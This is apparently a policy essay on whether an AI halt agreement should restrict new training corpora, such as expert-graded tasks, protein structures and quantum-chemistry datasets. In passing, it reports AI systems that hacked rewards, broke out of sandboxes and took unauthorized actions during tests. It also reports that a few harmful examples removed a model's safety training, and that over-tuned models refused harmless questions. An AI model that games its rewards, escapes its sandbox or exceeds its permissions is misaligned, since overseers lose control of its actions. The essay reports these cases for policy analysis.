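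Some figures come from the companies themselves. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes that the company has raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and has more than five million experts in its network. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, cites Foody's earlier claim that annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June 2026. Snorkel AI, a smaller supplier, reported annualized revenue of over $350 million, up from roughly $20 million a year before (Reuters, *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*). Annualized revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than actual sales over the past year.

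*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report in The Information about a financial document that put Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. That averages about $102 million a month, compared with $167 million at the June rate. Both figures can be right if sales rose steeply in the spring. About 91 per cent of the revenue came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor passed on roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, relaying Bloomberg, gives a similar share for contractors and puts their pay at more than $4 million a day.

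Vinn and Hu (2025) reported 2024 revenue of over $1 billion at Surge and $870 million at Scale. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion, though this figure is less certain. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025, according to Reuters' report on Snorkel.

Less is known about the buyers. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Anson Ho, in a newsletter published by Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on data, including such environments, in the billions. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites at about $20,000 each; 300 of them would cost about $6 million. A billion dollars would buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each, but it is small compared with the roughly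 $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

### What small sets have changed

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was good at continuing a text but unreliable at doing what a user asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors to turn it into InstructGPT. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. For each of another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and then used it for reinforcement learning.

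Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (about 5 × 10^21 FLOP), or 1.6 per cent of the 3,640 used for the original training. Under the 2025 draft agreement, a developer could train an existing model in this way without asking permission. But the raters were judging how useful the answers were, and the model's scores fell on some standard tests of reading and translation before the team corrected for it.

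Two studies from 2025 used harder problems and far less data. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions to these, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 26.7 to 50 per cent. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave 36.7 per cent. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3 per cent, which is only one more correct answer out of 30 than the chosen 1,000 gave.

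The training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. It used at most about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/400 of the amount that would need approval.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in *LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning*. They trained the same Qwen model on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1 per cent on the AIME.

Neither study is a clean test of expert-made data. s1 selected existing questions and used solutions written by Google's Gemini model, so its dataset combines curation with distillation. It does show that a small amount of text can matter if it is the right kind. Paying experts $2,000 for each of a thousand new problems with solutions would cost $2 million, well within a large developer's budget.

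Small training sets can also change how a model behaves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that a model could cheat. The trained model tried hard to get high scores by any means. In simulations, it attacked simulated systems, tampered with its own reward and broke out of its sandbox, the sealed area where it was supposed to work. Each environment can contain many tasks, so the set is not quite as small as it sounds, but the bad habits still spread well beyond the flawed tasks that had taught them.

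### Was the ability already there?

A thousand examples can hardly contain much mathematics, so sceptics infer that the model already had the ability from pretraining and that the examples only drew it out. Ye and colleagues largely agree, and their comparison supports this view. When they trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the same examples, it reached only 9.2 per cent on the AIME, and the two models differed mainly in what they had learned beforehand.

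Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea for reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On a single attempt, models did better after reinforcement learning. With enough attempts, sometimes hundreds, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, so a model that scores low on the first attempt may still be able to solve many of the problems.

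*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a Qwen mathematics model's score on a standard test rose by 29.1 percentage points after training with correct rewards and by 21.4 points after training with random ones. Random rewards carry no information about the answers, so they can't have taught the model mathematics. They mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, which suggests that Qwen already had useful habits that almost any training of this kind would strengthen. Both of the thousand-example studies also used Qwen models, so their gains may not carry over to other model families.

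Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found some evidence on the other side in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and code. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original failed however many times it tried. The teams' results may differ partly because they trained for different lengths of time. A short run probably reinforces what a model can already do, while a long and varied one might build new abilities.

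Even if the sceptics are right, cheap data could still matter under a halt agreement. A halt would leave the existing models in place, including any abilities they seldom use. If cheap data can draw those abilities out, it is one of the few ways to get more from the models without large training runs. Even if no new ability appeared, raising the first-attempt success rate from 2 per cent to 60 per cent matters a great deal to a user who cannot check 256 answers.

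### Does a skill carry over?

The 2025 agreement's exemption for specific applications depends on whether training on tasks in one field also improves a model in others.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did better at mathematics gained little elsewhere. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved it in other fields, while supervised training on worked solutions often made it worse at general tasks. Whether mathematics problems improve a model's general abilities can therefore depend on the training method.

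How much graded tasks help also depends on the field. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 graded examples in six areas for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, improved even when the training tasks came from other areas. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables showed large gains only when the model trained on tasks of the same kind.

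One founder in the trade told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others, and a researcher wanted tasks that draw on shared skills. The historian's folder might teach a model to weigh conflicting evidence, which would also help with detective work or auditing. It might equally teach only the conventions of English land records. Nobody could tell which from reading the folder. An official would have to run the kind of experiment that Huan and colleagues did, and that experiment might itself be restricted research.

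### Why this is the strongest candidate for restriction

Paying experts for tasks looks more like AI research than any other way of making a new corpus. The *Frascati Manual* asks what a collection is for, and here the answer is clear. The developer orders the folder of deeds to improve a model, and no library would have assembled it for its readers.

Graded tasks also fit the word "methods" in Article VIII better than scanned books do, because the grader operates inside the training run. It is a program or marking scheme that determines which behaviour training will reinforce. Demonstrations are harder to classify because they are closer to ordinary text.

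A task supplier also works from a list of things the model gets wrong, whereas a volunteer scans whatever is on the shelf. Beren Millidge compares the result to a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam since birth. His comparison also suggests a limit, since such a child may pass the exam but be hopeless in the jungle.

Training on demonstrations needs little computing, as the 26-minute run shows, but reinforcement learning needs more. The task vendor Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 each time a developer trains on a task, or $2,400 if the developer uses it five times. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has a reason to argue that cheap ones waste money, but the arithmetic is easy to follow.

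Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes the usual six more. Under the same assumptions, a 32-billion-parameter model that generates and trains on 32 million tokens per task would use roughly 8 × 10^18 FLOP per task. A thousand tasks would take 8 × 10^21 FLOP, just within the amount the draft allows without oversight, if inspectors count the attempts as part of training. About 12,000 tasks would reach 10^23 FLOP, the ceiling for further training of a model that predates the agreement. Shorter problems would take much less compute.

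A developer with half a million such tasks could use only a small fraction of them in a lawful run. The cap would therefore make the quality of tasks more important and their number less so. A company that now buys tasks in bulk might instead spend the same money on a few thousand that experts had checked repeatedly.

One argument against restriction is that much of the trade involves routine office work. Barber and Denain found that much of the growth is in tasks like filing expense reports or updating customer records, and Foody expects ordinary companies to train open models on their own work. A rule covering every graded task would also cover insurers and accountants, and perhaps many of the experts in Mercor's network, who may know as little about the model as the library's volunteer does. But a determined developer could use the same open model as an insurer, if it was released before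 the halt, and buy tasks from the same supplier.

### Scans, refusals and examinations

Three kinds of expert work seem to deserve an exception, and none of them is quite as separate as it appears.

Radiologists who mark tumours on scans for a single diagnostic tool have the best case that their work isn't restricted. The tool does one thing, its training run is small, and the 2025 agreement encourages such applications. Many of the labels also come from existing work. For *CheXpert*, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) used software to extract most labels from reports that radiologists had already written. Radiologists labelled only a few hundred studies themselves, to check the results.

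However, a labelled scan is also a problem with an answer, so a developer could use the same files as graded tasks for a general-purpose model that reads images. This would probably make the model better at reading X-rays. The exception would be harder to defend if the radiologists wrote out which diagnoses they considered and what ruled each one out, because a model might learn habits of diagnosis that also work outside medicine, such as on a faulty engine.

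Most supporters of a halt would want models to refuse harmful requests, and teaching them to do so takes little data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made Llama models considerably safer by adding a few hundred demonstrations, about 3 per cent of the training set. When they added too many, the models began to refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

But some of this data can also be used to make a model less safe. If a comparison pairs a refusal with a detailed answer, swapping the label teaches a model to prefer the detailed answer. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's caution with ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents. An exception for safety work would also be hard to limit to safety work. OpenAI presented InstructGPT as alignment research, meaning research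 on making models do what people intend, and it also made GPT-3 far more useful to customers. The same demonstrations served both purposes, so asking what the contractors or their employer intended would not separate safety work from product development.

Tests are the most awkward case. Any halt that permits some AI development will need good tests of what models can do, and only experts can write the hard ones. But a test question with a marking scheme is also a graded task, so it can be used for training. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) commissioned about 8,500 school mathematics problems and released 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Nothing in the problems themselves distinguishes the two groups, and the test set alone has about as many questions as the s1 team needed to fine-tune its model.

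Suppliers sell material for both training and testing. Foody writes that Mercor uses the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure in its work for laboratories and for other companies. Barber and Denain write that any environment can be used for reinforcement learning, for testing, or to produce successful attempts that a model is then trained on directly. An employee of one supplier guessed that requests for training outnumbered requests for testing by ten or twenty to one. Another supplier doubted that outsiders could easily tell how customers used what they bought.

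Examiners could keep their questions secret and run the tests themselves. That would prevent developers from training directly on the examination, but the marks alone would still help them improve their models. For example, a developer that learns its model fails on conflicting land records can ask the next historian it hires for training material on such records.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

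OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, after their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Each company's pause was short and voluntary, which makes it very different from a halt agreement, but the pauses give some idea of what developers mean by stopping.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that this run had restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. Neither statement mentions collecting data, ordering tasks or paying suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and product work continued, but did not say whether that included work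 on data.

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for unreleased models for several weeks, and that most RL had since resumed. The company told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that it wanted time to install live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. It did not say whether it kept buying or building environments during the pause.

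A more relevant measure came earlier, in April, when Anthropic froze all changes to the environments it used in production for about a month. Its statement says that by the spring it was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, staff tested and fixed environments they had already built. The company flagged more than 10 per cent of the production environments for faults such as reward hacking or broken tasks, and put them back only after repair. The freeze was a use rule because it controlled what could enter a training run. The statement doesn't say whether Anthropic kept ordering new tasks.

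If they did, the company would have come out of the freeze with a larger stock of tasks and a better way of checking them. At Mercor's June rate, its customers spend about $77 million every two weeks. Two weeks of deliveries would make little difference to a halt, but Scher and colleagues have in mind one that could last for decades, and stored tasks stay usable.

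## Building scientific datasets

Scientific measurements can stay useful even longer than a stock of graded tasks. In 1971, biologists began pooling protein structures in a public archive, which Google DeepMind used about half a century later to train AlphaFold, a model that predicts a protein's shape. Few of the biologists had any connection with AI, but AI companies and chemists have built recent datasets of molecules and materials specifically to train models. The 2025 agreement's exemption for specific applications would probably cover both kinds of work, as long as neither advanced AI's general capabilities.

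### The Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To share a structure in the 1960s, researchers had to mail boxes of punched cards or magnetic tapes listing the positions of its atoms. *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* recounts that the crystallographer Walter Hamilton offered at a 1971 symposium to host a common archive at Brookhaven National Laboratory. He flew straight to Cambridge to enlist Olga Kennard, who ran a crystallographic data centre there. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) opened that October with seven structures.

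The oldest way to determine a protein's structure is X-ray crystallography. A researcher purifies the protein, crystallizes it and shines X-rays through the crystals. The crystals scatter the rays into a pattern of spots, whose brightness gives only part of the information needed to map the protein's electrons. According to Berman and Burley, in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, researchers now get the rest in over 90 per cent of new crystal structures by starting from a similar structure, either one already in the archive or one predicted by software. They then fit the protein's atoms into the electron map and adjust them to agree with the measurements. The main alternative is electron microscopy of frozen samples, which needs no crystals. RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* reports that 53 per cent of the structures deposited in 2025 came from crystallography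 and 45 per cent from electron microscopy.

To deposit a structure, a researcher uploads the positions of the atoms and the experimental data behind them. Software checks that the chemistry is plausible and that the model fits the data. A specialist then checks details such as the amino-acid sequence and the names of any attached molecules. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of these specialists at about 20 worldwide. Depositing was voluntary at first, but most scientific journals now require it before they publish a structure. A rule against depositing would therefore keep many biologists from publishing their ordinary work.

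The archive grew slowly, from 13 structures in 1976 to 507 in 1990 and 13,583 in 2000, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*. By September 2026 it held more than 260,000. *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research* estimates that about 60,000 structural biologists have contributed.

Storing a structure costs far less than determining one. Berman and Burley calculate that in 2023 it cost about $420 to check and archive a new structure, and about $10 a year to keep it. Repeating the experiments behind all 214,070 structures then in the Protein Data Bank would have cost about $21 billion, or $98,000 each. *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month* gives a newer estimate of over $23 billion. That is more than OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026, so even a rich developer would struggle to rebuild the archive in private.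 Developers don't need to rebuild it, because the licence lets anyone use the data for any purpose, according to *RCSB protein data Bank*.

### How AlphaFold came out of it

Each protein entry in the archive pairs a sequence of amino acids with a measured shape, so it can be a training example for a model that predicts one from the other. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* reports that the first AlphaFold trained on the 29,427 structures left after its developers filtered out close relatives. Its successor, AlphaFold2, ranked first in the 2020 round of CASP, a regular test of methods for predicting protein structures.

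*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that AlphaFold2's design reaches high accuracy when trained on PDB structures alone. To improve accuracy further, the team used a network trained on PDB structures to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network on a mixture of predicted and measured structures. *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research* puts the mixture at three-quarters predictions and one-quarter PDB structures. A restriction on new measurements would not have stopped this step, because the measurements it relied on already existed.

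DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs proteins by computer. Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, write that the winners' work depended critically on open access to the archive. They work for the archive, so they have an interest in saying this, but the AlphaFold team's own results support them. Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*, describe a collection of predicted structures covering more than 214 million sequences, about 800 for every measured structure in the PDB.

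*The data universe of structural biology* notes that researchers already recognised in the 1960s that a collection of structures could help to predict new ones. A biologist who deposited a structure in 1976 could have known this, but could not have known that the successful method would be a neural network, that it would take more than forty years to arrive, or how many structures it would need. The archive held only 13 structures, too few for any experiment to show how many would be enough.

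Even in hindsight, no single deposited protein structure looks important, because removing one of the 29,427 used to train the first AlphaFold would hardly have changed the model. The archive became valuable for AI because thousands of people kept adding to it for their own reasons. Whatever the early depositors expected of structure prediction, they were thinking of a tool for biology. They had no general-purpose models on which to test whether protein structures would help a machine program or plan.

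### Labels from quantum mechanics

Chemists can also calculate data instead of measuring it. Most of the large datasets of molecules and materials come from density functional theory (DFT), a way of approximating how electrons behave. A chemist specifies the atoms and their positions. The software starts with an estimate of how the electrons are spread around the atoms, then calculates the forces on the electrons and how they would rearrange. It repeats this with the new arrangement until the result stops changing, and then calculates the total energy, *E*.

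The force on each atom follows from how the energy changes when that atom moves, F = −∂E/∂r, where r is the atom's position. A water molecule has three atoms, so its label has ten numbers: one energy and nine force components, three for each atom. A neural network takes the atoms' positions as input and learns to predict those numbers. Once trained, it can estimate them much faster than the DFT software.

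Chemists often use software to find the most stable arrangement of a group of atoms. The software calculates the force on each atom, moves the atom slightly in that direction, and repeats until the forces nearly vanish. Every step can become a training example. *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) Dataset and Models* (2025) describes more than 27 million structures taken from such calculations on about 230,000 crystals, an average of 117 per crystal. The crystals were built from just 50,000 molecules, so the number of structures is a poor guide to the variety of chemistry in the dataset.

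The Materials Project, which began at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in 2011, offers calculated properties for more than 150,000 materials. Newer collections contain far more calculations. OMat24, a materials dataset, has about 118 million, according to *Zatom-2* (2026). OMol25, a similar dataset for molecules, has more than 140 million, covering 83 elements and groups of up to 350 atoms. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) reports that building OMol25 took billions of core-hours. A core-hour is one hour of work by one core of an ordinary processor.

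A halt agreement's compute cap might not cover any of this work. If a core performs ten billion operations a second, a billion core-hours come to 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, more than three times the amount at which a training run would need approval under the 2025 agreement. But these operations produce labels rather than a trained model, and they run on ordinary processors instead of the AI chips that inspectors would be watching.

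Calculated labels are also hard to classify under the kinds of data a treaty might name. A computer generates them, but the information comes from physics and the chemist's choice of atoms, not from an AI model, so a limit on AI-generated data would not apply. The phrase "data generation" in the draft treaties' definition of AI methods describes this work much better than it describes scanning a book. However, that definition concerns methods used to create frontier models, and OMol25's labels are for training models of atoms.

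Meta's AI research group led the work on OMol25, which was plainly built to train models, including the UMA family, which predicts the behaviour of molecules and materials. Researchers already had dozens of molecular datasets, but *UMA* (2025) explains that these were hard to combine because their makers had used different approximations. OMol25 uses a single, accurate method throughout. A ban based on the collector's purpose would cover OMol25 but not most of the PDB, although neither has an obvious connection with superintelligence.

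### Governments that build datasets for AI

Some governments now want to gather scientific data specifically for AI. In June 2025 the British government announced up to £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium based at the Diamond Light Source, an X-ray facility in Oxfordshire. Its researchers plan to measure how drug-like molecules attach to proteins, and hope to produce about twenty times as much of this data as scientists worldwide had collected in the previous fifty years. A file from OpenBind would look much like one that a biologist had deposited in the Protein Data Bank to explain how an enzyme works.

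The American programme, the Genesis Mission, is broader. The White House announced it in late 2025, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes its aim as building AI systems trained on massive scientific datasets to speed up research. Its executive order gives the job to the Department of Energy and calls for both scientific models and AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. A model that predicts the strength of an alloy would probably qualify for the 2025 agreement's exemption. An agent that plans and runs experiments would have a weaker claim, because that is also much of what an AI researcher does.

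Others want the US government to go further. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, a recommendation from a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology, calls for a single point of access to high-quality biological data, official standards for making data ready for AI, and a network of "cloud labs" for researchers. *Kickstarting Collaborative, AI-Ready Datasets in the Life Sciences with Government-funded Projects* (DeBenedictis, Andrew and Kelly, 2025) suggests that non-profit organisations should ask scientists which data would be most useful for predictive models, and that the government should pay to collect it.

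There is a good scientific case for such programmes. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), summarising a report by the US National Academies, says that high-quality, well-organised data are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, where AlphaFold succeeded. A government that joined a halt would probably want similar successes to remain possible in other areas, and the exemption for specific applications would allow this if its premise is right.

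### What a general-purpose model could learn

The premise is that scientific data improves models in its own field and leaves general-purpose models much as they were. There is good evidence for the first part. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests on two biological models, ESM3, which works with proteins, and Evo 2, which works with DNA. ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2's developers left out the viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and the model made poor predictions about human viruses. Its predictions improved when other researchers later gave it some of the missing data.

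Those experiments can't show what a chatbot would have learned from the same data. To test this directly, researchers would train two copies of a general-purpose model further, using the same number of operations for each. One copy would train on ordinary text, and the other on a mixture in which protein or materials data replaced some of the text. This replacement would imitate a capped run. Researchers would then compare the two copies on law, programming, planning and other tasks unrelated to laboratory work, and would need to repeat the test with larger models.

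Without that test, we can still estimate how much of a training run scientific data would take up. If the PDB's 260,000 structures averaged 1,000 amino acids and each amino acid were one token, their sequences would come to 260 million tokens, or 0.014 per cent of the 1.8 trillion tokens in the largest run allowed under the draft cap. If each of OMat24's 118 million calculations involved 20 atoms, and a developer wrote out the energy and every position and force at four tokens per number, the materials data would come to about 57 billion tokens, or 3 per cent of the run. Either dataset would fit, but including it would be worthwhile only if the model learned more from it than from the text it replaced.

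Training on a table of forces might not improve a model's abilities in other fields. The table contains no arguments, plans or corrected mistakes, so a model could become very good at predicting the next force without learning anything useful about contracts or computer code.

However, a developer could turn a PDB entry into a graded task instead of presenting it as a table. The model might have to work out which change would disable an enzyme and defend its answer. Whether such training carries over to other fields can depend on the training method, as Huan and colleagues found with mathematics. So the same protein structures could count as application-specific in one format and general in another, and a biologist who deposits them has no control over which format a developer uses.

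Records of how scientists work may pose more of a problem than their results do. A cloud lab could log every instruction, failed attempt and change of plan. From those logs, as from the peer-review reports that Wiley holds, a model might learn how to notice that an approach is failing and what to try next. The PDB contains almost no such records, because depositors upload the finished structure and its supporting data, not a record of the months of failed attempts to grow crystals.

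A general-purpose model can also benefit from scientific data without training on it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) notes that scientists are combining biological models with general-purpose reasoning models and AI agents. An agent that can call AlphaFold can do things it could not do alone, even though its parameters are unchanged. Whether this counts as an advance in general capabilities depends on whether an official assesses the model or the whole system. Adding one tool for each branch of science looks like a slow way to build superintelligence, and Beren Millidge made a similar argument about paying experts to teach one skill after another. But an agent with many good scientific tools could still speed up research in several fields at once, possibly including AI chip design.

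Some scientific models also now extend beyond a single field. *Zatom-2* combines data on molecules and materials, and UMA's developers call it universal, meaning universal for atoms. Such models cover much of chemistry but cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. It seems reasonable to call them application-specific, but a treaty would have to state this explicitly because "one field" no longer describes them accurately.

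The exemption applies to research and doesn't lift the compute cap. The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the cap. Biologists could keep sequencing DNA under the 2025 draft agreement, but anyone who wanted to train another model of that size on the results would need a special exception.

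### Data that is dangerous in its own field

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research mainly because it could lead to superintelligence. A government might instead restrict a dataset because a model trained on it could help someone cause a disaster in a single field, even though the same dataset might not improve a general-purpose model at all. The exemption for specific applications is a sensible way to keep a halt narrow, but it doesn't protect against this danger, because a specialized biological model could itself be dangerous.

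The most developed proposal for dealing with this concerns data about pathogens. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues would sort new biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Data, by broad category | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of use |
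| 2 | Data on how certain animal viruses spread and avoid detection | Accredited users |
| 3 | Data linking human viruses to the harm they do | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than those found in nature | Advance screening |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that had been checked could leave. If they trained a model on highly hazardous data, the model's parameters would have to stay inside too. Health researchers already use similar systems for patient records, though not for large AI training runs.

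The proposal is mainly about access. Scientists could still make the measurements, but they would have to classify the data before starting, and a committee would review the classification within a fixed time. Scientists could appeal. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to both companies and publicly funded researchers. The rules would not cover existing data.

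Axios exaggerated the support for this plan when it reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. The abstract of the *Science* article says only that they endorsed an earlier appeal, issued after a 2025 conference on biotechnology at Asilomar, California. That appeal asked for steps to prevent the use of AI in bioweapons development, including some system of data controls. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that each appeal needed endorsements from at least a tenth of those attending. Four of the *Science* article's twelve authors had joined the appeal on AI. Support for controlling some pathogen data is therefore fairly broad, but the five levels are the article's own suggestion.

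Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues acknowledge the weakest part of their framework. It assumes that a model needs data closely related to a dangerous ability to gain that ability, and that measurements of what a virus does are more hazardous than its genetic sequence. Yet some models already predict how well viruses will survive and reproduce from sequences alone. If models can also work out a virus's other properties from ordinary sequences, the framework's higher levels would restrict the wrong data. The researchers say the framework would then need revision, and they call for more tests in which developers add or remove particular datasets.

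Another difficulty is that much pathogen data is already public. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author, told Axios that the concern is biological models, including those that outsiders might retrain on public data the original developers deliberately left out, rather than off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Rules for new data can't prevent such retraining. They may still be worthwhile, because some of the most worrying data does not seem to exist yet. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* reports the National Academies' finding that no known dataset could train a model to design a completely new virus. A government that waited until such a dataset was online would be too late to control it, so the finding is not a good reason to wait.

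Determined governments might get around the controls anyway. A RAND report described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* concludes that well-resourced groups can circumvent limits on access, so authorities also need ways to detect misuse. Poorer laboratories, meanwhile, may struggle to meet the requirements. The *Science* article, as quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), says governments should make sure that biosecurity rules do not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or countries. It proposes public funding for the secure computers, but somebody would still have to give foreign scientists access to them.

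The plan would also conflict with the PDB's tradition of openness. Level 1 includes many viral protein structures, and the PDB held about 21,400 viral protein structures in November 2024. More than 4,600 of these are from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, and they contributed to the design of vaccines and the drug Paxlovid. The existing structures would remain open. Access to new ones might require registration and a record of each download, but journals would still expect authors to deposit them in a freely accessible archive.

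Bloomfield and his co-authors would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic essay from the University of Virginia, argues that this exception would be hardest to use at the start of an outbreak, when it would matter most. Scientists shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were using early laboratory results within weeks. The World Health Organization did not declare a pandemic until March. An expert panel would have had to decide in January whether to lift the restrictions, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

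## Where a line could be drawn, tested on hard cases

The pathogen framework sorts data by the harm it could do in one field. A halt agreement would need some other basis for restricting a corpus, because its concern is AI that becomes more capable in general. The simplest argument for a restriction runs as follows:

1. A halt aims to stop AI capability from rising at a fixed amount of training compute.
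2. Better training data raises capability at fixed compute.
3. New corpora are better data.
4. A halt agreement should therefore restrict the making of new corpora.

None of the drafts makes this argument in full. Scher comes closest when he writes that improvements to training data can contribute to dangerous capabilities, but he proposes only rules on use.

### Objections to the premises

In the 2025 agreement, Scher and colleagues aim to keep AI well short of superintelligence rather than to stop every rise in capability. They set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP partly to leave a buffer against progress that happens anyway. Such a halt can tolerate some capability gains from data, and officials can lower the ceiling if those gains grow.

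But small gains add up over decades. If better data alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.3 a year, that compute would fall more than 100-fold in eighteen years. A run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, could then match a run of 10^24 today. Lowering the limits to keep up would eventually bring ordinary computers under inspection. The argument therefore holds if the stated purpose of a halt is to prevent gains that are large or that keep accumulating. The draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't need this qualification, because its research article covers improvements to methods, however small.

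There is good evidence that better data raises capability, although most of the measured gains come from curation and some appear only on certain tests. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) adds two examples of small models that beat larger ones. An image model with 170 million parameters outlines objects more accurately than Google's PaliGemma, which has 3 billion. After fine-tuning, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered questions better than GPT-3.5, which normally outperforms it by a wide margin. Neither example adds much to the case for a halt, because the image models differ in design as well as data, and each comparison covers only a single task. The 2025 agreement encourages this kind of narrow success.

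Gupta and colleagues also conjecture that a model's size limits it at first, while it is learning grammar and form, and that its data limits it later, when it needs correct content. If they are right, a cap that stopped large models from growing would leave those models at the stage where data matters most.

The weakest premise is that new corpora are better data. The two hundred parish histories would be new to almost any model, but in a capped training run they would displace text from which it might learn more. A defender of the argument could reply that people seldom make training corpora at random. A company that pays $2,000 for a graded task expects its models to improve, and usually has test results to guide what it orders. This reply supports the narrower premise that corpora developers order for training tend to be better data, which does not cover most scanning, linguistics or laboratory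 work.

### Restricting training instead of collection

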